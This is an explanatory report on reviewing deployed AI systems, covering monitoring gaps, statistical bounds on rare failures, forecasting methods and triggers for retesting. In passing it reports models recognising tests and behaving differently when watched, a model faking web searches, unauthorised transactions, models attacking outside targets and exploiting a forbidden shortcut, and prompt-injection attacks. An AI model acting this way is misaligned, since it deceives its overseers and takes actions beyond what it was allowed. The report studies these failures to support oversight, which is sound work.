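# Reviewing AI Systems After Deployment as Capabilities and Use Grow

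## What post-deployment review is and why release testing is not enough

Post-deployment review means checking artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people already use, then deciding whether to leave each system as it is, repair it, restrict it, or take it out of service. Other industries do something similar. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines across the population after they go on sale, and by about 2008 software engineers were building routine monitoring into their running services. The practice is much younger for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write, code, answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields. Yet at least 700 million people already use leading AI systems each week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

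### Basic terms

Suppose an electrical retailer puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about orders, returns and faulty appliances. The assistant runs on a *model*, the trained network that produces the text, which the retailer rents from a large AI developer. The retailer adds instructions about its returns policy, a tool that looks up orders, a filter for abusive language and a chat window. Customers interact only with the *system*, which is the model plus these additions.

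*Deployment* is putting a system into working use. It is external when customers can reach the assistant, and internal when a developer's own staff use a system for their work. Internal deployment can happen well before the public sees the system. *Release testing* is evaluation before a version goes live. Here, the developer checks the model for dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour, and the retailer tries a few hundred typical customer questions. *Monitoring* is measurement during operation, such as counting complaints or reading a sample of conversations.

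A *safeguard* is anything that prevents or limits harm. Examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and requiring a member of staff to approve any refund above £200. An *incident* is an event in which the system caused harm or came close to it. If the assistant tells a customer how to bypass the thermal cut-out on a fan heater, that is an incident whether the heater catches fire or the customer decides not to follow the instructions.

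### How a system that passed its tests can fail later

The retailer's testers may well have asked about fan heaters and received sensible answers. But *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a language model can give different answers to the same question, and that the difference is sometimes large. A bad answer that occurs once in many thousands of conversations will probably not appear in a few hundred tests, but it will appear regularly once enough customers ask.

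Customers also do things that nobody thought to test. They paste in wiring diagrams, or write in a language that was rare in the model's training data, which can be enough to get past a safeguard. In June 2020 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began to let outside programmers build on its models through an application programming interface (API). Over the next two years, it found that the misuse that occurred was often not the kind it had feared most. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) judges the frameworks for anticipating misuse still immature, especially for systems whose capabilities depend on context, the wording of requests and the tools around them. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

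After release, the retailer may start selling gas boilers, rewrite the assistant's instructions, or give it a web browser. The earlier test results are then for a system that no longer exists. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives adding a browser or a calculator as an example of a change that can alter performance. It also mentions interactions between two AI systems, which are very hard to test for in advance. For the retailer, that might be a customer's AI shopping agent negotiating a refund with the assistant.

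Another difficulty with release testing is that some models can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do this, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five closed questions about a transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The transcript's score was the share of questions on which the model classed it as a test. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest did best.

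That is a measurement of an ability, which a model may have without acting on it. Li and colleagues did not examine behaviour, but they cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness and saw safety-relevant behaviour change. Test awareness could skew results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it is in a test, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. The term "evaluation awareness" may also cover more than one thing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a replication on 37 open models, concludes that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

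A developer can use live traffic to partly check whether a model recognises when it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a second model to detect responses in which the language model Beam said it was in a test. The rate of such responses in safety evaluations was consistent with the rate in deployment, except in the evaluation of jailbreaks (prompts that try to defeat a safeguard). This is mildly reassuring, but the report cautions that a model may recognise a test without saying so, which makes such counts a lower bound. Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

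### What NIST found when it surveyed the field

In NIST's March 2026 report, AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues try to map what people do about this. They start the post-deployment period once a system is in "at least partial working operation", so a pilot with fifty of the retailer's customers counts. They define monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or otherwise. They cover only the system and the components it directly interacts with, leaving out wider matters such as economic trends or the spread of AI through society.

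The report started from 23 papers and a draft set of categories, based partly on suggestions from three language models. In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then held three virtual workshops, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, but the report puts total participation at over 250. The literature grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. This work produced six categories of monitoring.

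| Category | What it measures | A question for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Are answers about returns still correct after a model update? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | How often does the order lookup fail? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Do customers follow advice that they ought to question? |
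| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Can someone talk the assistant into a false refund? |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and guidelines | Do its answers respect consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Across all customers, does the repair advice do more good than harm? |

Practitioners said they had no trusted standards for monitoring methods and were often unsure what to measure. They lacked agreed baselines, thresholds at which a change in performance should prompt action, and reliable sets of correct answers to compare with a live system's output. They were also unsure who should monitor and who had to fix any problems found. For the retailer, this means nobody can say how many conversations to read each week or how far the error rate may rise before someone must act. Participants also said they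 had trouble keeping human checks in step with fast rollouts.

Human factors had the longest list of gaps. The subject came up proportionally more often among workshop participants than in the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign of neglect. The only difficulty they list as specific to security is detecting deceptive behaviour, including behaviour that changes under observation. Models that recognise tests therefore remain a problem after release, because they might also recognise monitoring.

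All of this is evidence about what practitioners struggle with, not about how often monitoring fails. NIST invited the participants to the smaller workshops, worked from notes rather than recordings, and ended its literature search in June 2025, before much of the recent growth in long-running AI agents.

### Who can see what

One problem is that no single party sees all of a deployed system. For example, evidence of the bad advice about the fan heater would be spread across several places.

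The developer knows the model best because it has the weights, the training records and the results of its own tests. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also scan the conversations, subject to its privacy commitments, but it will not see what the customer did with the heater afterwards. If the retailer gets the model through another company, the developer may know very little about how it is used unless someone downstream monitors that use and reports back.

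A cloud host can know which businesses use which models, and Stein and Dunlop would like regulators to have that information by sector and region. Hosts are reluctant to share it because of competition and privacy concerns. The retailer, as the business customer, has the instructions, order records and complaints. It does not have the training data and may not know why a new version of the model answers differently. It also may not know which other AI tools its employees use through personal accounts.

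The user sees only one conversation and its outcome, so they can't tell whether a thousand other people got the same advice. A neighbour whose flat fills with smoke as a result may never learn that an AI system was involved.

Participants in the NIST workshops said that outside evaluations are often one-off events. Outside evaluators also see only what the developer lets them see, and this can determine what they find. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

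Regulators usually have the least access to information about how AI systems are used. In 2024 Stein and Dunlop wrote that governments did not yet have the power to obtain this information, except for competition authorities, mostly when they inspected mergers. They also wrote that AI incidents were reported only through voluntary programmes. Several jurisdictions have since created frameworks for transparency and incident reporting, though Bengio and colleagues consider them too recent to judge. In *Position*, a paper addressed to governments, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue for linking three kinds of record: where companies have integrated a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Without those links, no one can use the records to connect a use to a harm. The obstacle to linking them is partly legal, because conversation logs contain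 personal data that a company may have no right to share.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they fit in files that anyone can copy. While a developer keeps those files to itself, every request runs on machines it controls or has under contract, so it can replace the model, add a filter or shut off access.

Publishing the weights ends that arrangement. People download the files to their own computers, and taking down the original page doesn't remove those copies. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each holder decides whether to install it. Holders can also train the model further (fine-tuning), which may weaken its safeguards. One workshop participant told NIST that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Monitoring is harder because people run their own copies, so their use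 may not pass through any central party.

A retailer that runs such a model on its own servers can still shut down its own assistant, but neither the retailer nor the developer can shut down anyone else's. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that open release also helps review, because more researchers can study how a highly capable model behaves.

### The case for iterative deployment, and the worry about it

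If tests before release cannot find everything, one response is to release in steps and learn from each. OpenAI has repeatedly argued for this approach, called *iterative deployment*. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, discusses the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that planning in a vacuum was very difficult because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far. It preferred to deploy less powerful versions first and learn through a tight feedback loop while the stakes were relatively low, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. A gradual transition would also give institutions time to adapt and to regulate. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

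Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) made the narrower claim that there is a limit to what a developer can learn in a laboratory, because it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. OpenAI would therefore release new systems gradually to a steadily broadening group. Offering its most capable models through its own services and API would let it monitor misuse and build defences against what people actually did. Both depend on the developer keeping control of the model weights.

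OpenAI explained the reasoning behind post-deployment review in its 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*. It argued that if AGI arrives in a sudden jump, the only way to prepare is to be unusually cautious with today's systems, as OpenAI was when it first held back GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This argument depends on each system resembling its successor closely enough for the lessons to carry over. OpenAI conceded that such lessons are "useful but not definitive" for future systems, and that some risks might become unacceptable, in which case it might restrict a model to secure settings or trusted users. It restated its position in July 2026, after limited internal use of a model for very long tasks exposed failures that its release tests had missed.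 *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and then restored limited access under closer monitoring.

But learning from a deployed system takes time. Someone has to notice a failure, understand it and correct it, and developers may release new systems, and people may adopt them, faster than anyone can do that work. The retailer's developer might replace its model before anyone has worked out what the old one was telling people about heaters. Stein and Dunlop complained in 2024 that AI was spreading rapidly while information about its deployment was missing. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the 2026 international report, called the gap between the pace of technological advance and the ability to implement effective safeguards "a critical challenge", in a statement quoted in AAP's *2026 International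 AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. He and his colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

A related dispute concerns who should bear the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the 2025 post tilts the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that empirical study of safety could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow development as systems approach the ability to improve themselves.

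## Estimating what release testing missed

Suppose the developer of the retailer's assistant runs 100,000 test conversations before release and finds no dangerous answers. The failure rate may still be above zero, but the number of clean tests limits how high it can plausibly be. Multiplying that limit by the amount of use gives the highest plausible number of failures.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the unknown probability that a single test produces a failure. Assume that *p* is the same for every test and that the tests are independent, meaning that one result does not alter the odds of the next. One test is then clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* tests are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

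(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the *rule of three*, gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean tests. If the retailer tries 300 questions about fan heaters and every answer is safe, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

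Even one failure in testing considerably raises the upper bound on the failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control programs that learn by trial and error, calculates how many trials it takes to show with 90% confidence that a simulated robot fails no more than 5% of the time. It takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Regulatory guidance also applies the rule to side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. Companies should estimate their frequency from the number of patients studied, not from the number of reports that doctors and patients happen to send in. This method can make a side effect look more common than it is. An AI developer that learns of a new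 failure from a complaint could do the same, since the tests that missed the failure put an upper limit on its rate, which the complaint does not provide.

A modest set of tests is enough to detect fairly common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without failing. AdvBench is larger than that, with 520 harmful requests. But the number of tests needed is proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and one in ten million takes about 30 million.

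### From a rate to a number of failures

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by *exposure*, the number of uses in which the failure could occur. ChatGPT's exposure is very large. In November 2026, Adam Fry, who is responsible for OpenAI's consumer products, said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The same site's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists 800 million for October 2025, so the number grew by half in about a year.

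These figures count people, not uses. If we assume each person makes ten requests a week, exposure is 12 billion uses a week. That is at least the right order of magnitude, since Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) say in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day.

By the rule of three, 100,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 100,000. Over 12 billion uses a week, that would mean up to 360,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 360,000. To lower the upper limit to one failure a week, the developer would need 36 billion tests without a failure, equal to three weeks of ChatGPT prompts.

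The table shows what happens at different true failure rates, again assuming independent tests.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 100,000 tests | Expected failures in 1 billion uses | Expected failures in 12 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 100 | 1,200 |

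A failure that occurs once in ten million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100,000 tests, but the developer should expect it about 100 times in a billion uses. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

The expected number of failures also depends on what the developer counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by query volume in the same way, under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, a wider one adds any answer that should have been a refusal, and the widest also adds gibberish. A wider definition can raise the estimate but not lower it, so readers need to know which definition was used to interpret the figure.

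### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but often they don't, sometimes by design. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its mental-health tests around cases that existing models handled badly, so their error rates do not represent average traffic. Hard tests like these can overstate the failure rate in ordinary use, while tests of typical questions can understate it because they leave out the wiring diagrams and rare languages that real customers bring.

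More tests of the same kind don't solve this. Suppose only 200 of the developer's 100,000 test conversations are in Welsh. The bound for Welsh conversations is then 3/200, or 1.5%, which is 500 times the overall bound, and a million more tests in English would not lower it.

If a model can recognise tests, the bound may apply only to its behaviour in them. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 was asked to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations and about 5% of real conversations.

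A separate problem is that failures are concentrated in certain kinds of input, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) observes. Suppose the developer reached 100,000 tests by running 1,000 different prompts 100 times each. If the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, the repeats add no information, and the developer has only 1,000 independent tests. The bound then rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 1,000, and the number of weekly failures it permits from 360,000 to 36 million.

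Readers cannot always tell these cases apart from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In Google's Gemini report, each challenge got 5 to 30 attempts, depending on its complexity. None of these counts can be used directly as *n* in the rule of three. A reported 0% with no denominator is even harder to interpret, since it might be a small number rounded down.

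Testers also have to notice the failures that occur. When a medical study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to AI tests. If the program that grades the answers misses half of all dangerous ones, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*. A test that stops after one reply cannot reveal a failure that appears only after fifty replies.

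### Forecasting failures that have not appeared yet

A model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth attempt, and some refused requests come much closer to succeeding than others. A pass-or-fail test doesn't record these differences. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use them to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test set. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

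The researchers first measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. In the main experiment, that behaviour was giving instructions for one of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries per substance to try to draw out the instructions. Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken a lot of compute, so for most experiments the researchers instead calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it.

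The next step converts the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small test set into a score, −log(−log *p*), and takes the ten highest scores, which belong to the most dangerous queries. The method then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 forecasts the score of the worst query among 100,000.

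For illustration, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the most dangerous has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold step cuts it by another third, to about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would have about a 1 in 60 chance of getting the harmful answer, even though no query in the test had a chance above 1 in 10,000.

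The justification for the straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the line is approximately straight at the extreme end. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that pattern for language models, but the main evidence for the straight line is that forecasts based on it often worked.

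Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. For the average to be that high, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, however, the average absolute error was below 0.02. Low forecasts give developers false confidence, and these forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the simpler method.

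The team also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. An attacker who keeps trying mediocre prompts may eventually succeed.

Calculating the probability of one specific sentence is a shortcut, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check with real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 10,000 queries and at least 100 answers to each. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would get the harmful information more than half the time. They also tested ordinary business use, with 100,000 sets of instructions like those the retailer writes for its assistant, and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.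 Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. However, a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does in an open-ended task.

In these experiments, deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 test queries to 12 billion uses is a factor of 12 million. The researchers think their line would extend that far, but checking it would take millions to billions of queries. Each line is also based on only ten points, so a few unusual queries can tilt it. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source. If customers start asking about gas boilers, a forecast based on questions about fan heaters may be useless.

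### Cheaper estimates of rare failures

Several papers in 2026 tried to make the underlying measurements more realistic or less resource-intensive. Angell and colleagues tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests succeeded. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% succeeded at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

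Generating 10,000 answers to every query is impractical, so the team altered each model's internal signals to make an unsafe version that often gave harmful answers. They sampled from that version and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely it was in the real model. This technique, called *importance sampling*, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimates could then be used in the same kind of extreme-value forecast for queries the team had not tested. But harmless rewording of a query could shift its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise suggests that its direct estimates could be used in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

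Another approach divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and so on for six steps, the final event has a probability of one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) used this approach to estimate how often models generate extremely long or repetitive output, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals, so outside evaluators could use it. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the paper warns against reading the results as rates in deployment.

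*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses the clustering of failures in a method that learns which inputs cause them, samples mostly from those inputs and corrects for the imbalance. The estimated failure rates of models that were all more than 99.9% accurate still differed by up to 2.4 times. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasting method to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. It also trains the agents so that their worst results are easier to forecast, which makes failures easier to plan for but not necessarily rarer.

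### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's 2026 study deals with the other weakness, that tests do not resemble real use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the bad replies, and the team used their rate as the forecast for the new model. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to see how close the forecast was. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

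Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least 1.5 times, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. In the categories where the team could compare it with OpenAI's existing tests of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests. The method was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many rates had barely changed.

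The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over a billion replies, that would mean 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. The team traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that better engineering could make the forecasts much more accurate.

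Outside researchers rarely have a developer's logs, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still close enough to be useful for an independent check.

Replaying real conversations makes the tests more representative, but a limited sample can still miss rare failures. The study was designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates of about 3 in 100,000 or above, the same as the upper limit in the earlier example. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing one is about 10%. Old conversations also cannot show what people will do with a capability the old model lacked.

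### Small percentages of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations that included explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, these shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. With 1.2 billion users, they would come to 840,000 and 1.8 million, although the shares may have changed.

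To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and measured how often matching conversations occurred in ChatGPT traffic. It also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, and explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05%. The share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages, so multiplying the share of users by the number of messages would overstate the number of such messages sevenfold.

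OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis that "may change materially" as its methods and users change, and it gave no margin of error. An error of 0.01 percentage points would now amount to 120,000 people. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones, and OpenAI said it accepted some false alarms to find more of the real cases. The categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

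These figures estimate how many people may be in distress, not how often ChatGPT harms them. They include a person who mentions suicidal plans and gets a careful answer and a crisis number. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in both areas by 65% in real traffic, but it did not publish the rate before or after. On tests chosen to be difficult, its automated graders rated 92% of the new model's responses as satisfactory for mental health and 91% for self-harm and suicide. Because ordinary conversations are not selected this way, multiplying the remaining 8% or 9% by the number of people in distress would not give a sound estimate of failures. Clinicians who judged responses to such difficult conversations agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so it is also uncertain what counts as a failure. Without the failure rate in ordinary traffic,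 nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many people in distress got a bad answer.

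## Deciding when to test a deployed system again

A failure rate estimated before release holds only for the version tested and the people using it at the time, so some of the old test results no longer apply when either changes. A *review trigger* is a change or date that obliges the developer to test a deployed system again. Retesting everything after every small edit would take up all the reviewers' time, but a developer that waits for an obvious reason will often learn about the problem from its customers first.

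### Changes that put an old test out of date

New weights can alter any behaviour, so the developer has to repeat all its release tests. It also needs regression tests, which check whether old failures have come back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing the GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. A model's weights can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, that figures for older models may come from later versions than those first launched.

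Editing a system's instructions doesn't change its weights, but it can change its test results considerably. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous requests, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 38.0% to 7.4%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. So if the retailer edits the assistant's instructions, it needs to repeat the affected tests with the exact wording it will deploy.

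A new tool lets a system do new things and exposes it to new material. A system given a web browser, for example, may open a page that contains hidden instructions for the model, an attack called *prompt injection*. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 such attacks on Astra. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Tests of a new tool should also allow repeated attempts.

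When customers fine-tune a model, they create weights that the developer has never tested. A developer with thousands of business customers can't run every test on every version. But before offering fine-tuning, it can find out how far fine-tuning weakens its safeguards, and it can then run a short automatic test on each customer's model.

Many models can also reason for longer, using more computation per answer. This may improve their work, but it can affect the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. A developer should therefore test at both the highest setting it offers and the one most customers use.

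Better prompting methods can make a deployed system more capable without any change to the system. For example, a model that failed at a task last month may succeed once someone publishes a way of breaking the task into steps. The developer then has to repeat its capability tests using the new method.

When a system gains a new group of users, it needs tests based on what those users will ask. OpenAI, for instance, tests its models separately for users under 18, with stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges.

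As use grows, the developer needs to run more tests even if the system stays the same. If use grows tenfold, the developer needs ten times as many tests without a failure to keep the same upper limit on the number of failures in deployment.

Finally, an incident is a reason to retest even if nothing else has changed, because it may expose a gap in the original tests. After its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a new test around the same kind of hacking problem and planted a forbidden shortcut to the answer in the surrounding infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this narrow test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

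### Capability gained without retraining

Tools, prompting and extra computation can make an existing model more capable at little cost. Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed these techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), along with programs that organise a model's work (scaffolding), ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating data for further training.

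They compared these techniques by estimating the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. Suppose a browser raises a model's score on a test from 40% to 50%, and training the model with five times as much computation would also raise its score to 50%. The browser's compute-equivalent gain is then 5. Most of the techniques in the review had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Where fine-tuning was needed, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

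The researchers ran no experiments, and each gain applies to particular benchmarks. Multiplying the gains from several techniques would not reliably predict the gain from combining them. The models are also several generations old. But developers still find new uses for models they have already trained. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix on *dots*, always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card.

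Release tests can also miss capabilities a system already has, a problem called *under-elicitation*. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in its tests. The employee thought this didn't matter because the model was far enough below the danger thresholds. That margin shrinks as models improve, so the same under-elicitation would matter more for a later model.

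### Fixed dates, capability thresholds and change-based triggers

Testing on fixed dates catches changes that nobody announces, such as a jailbreak spreading online or a gradual shift in who uses the system. But the interval is somewhat arbitrary, because a system might change ten times in six months or not at all. Testing in response to a change happens sooner, but it depends on someone noticing the change and deciding that it matters, and the people best placed to notice may also be the ones who want to ship the update.

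Capability thresholds work better for deciding which safeguards a model needs than for deciding when to test it, since a developer usually has to test the model to learn whether it has crossed one. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach Critical, its highest level of cybersecurity capability. After further evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that the model had reached that level. A model at this level, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

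A developer can avoid this problem by using a measure that is easier to track as a warning. Anthropic's earlier policy used *effective compute*, which adjusts training computation for improvements in method. The *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* discussion describes a rule that called for a comprehensive assessment if, since the last one, effective compute had grown more than fourfold or six months had passed. Google DeepMind's original Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

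By Davidson and colleagues' measure, a single good tool could improve a system more than Anthropic's fourfold increase. A trigger that counted only training would miss that improvement, which is a good reason to set a date for retesting as well. The date also has to be binding. One participant in the discussion objected that Anthropic had only promised to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and would have preferred a firm commitment to one at least every six months.

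### Reassessment rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and in the EU

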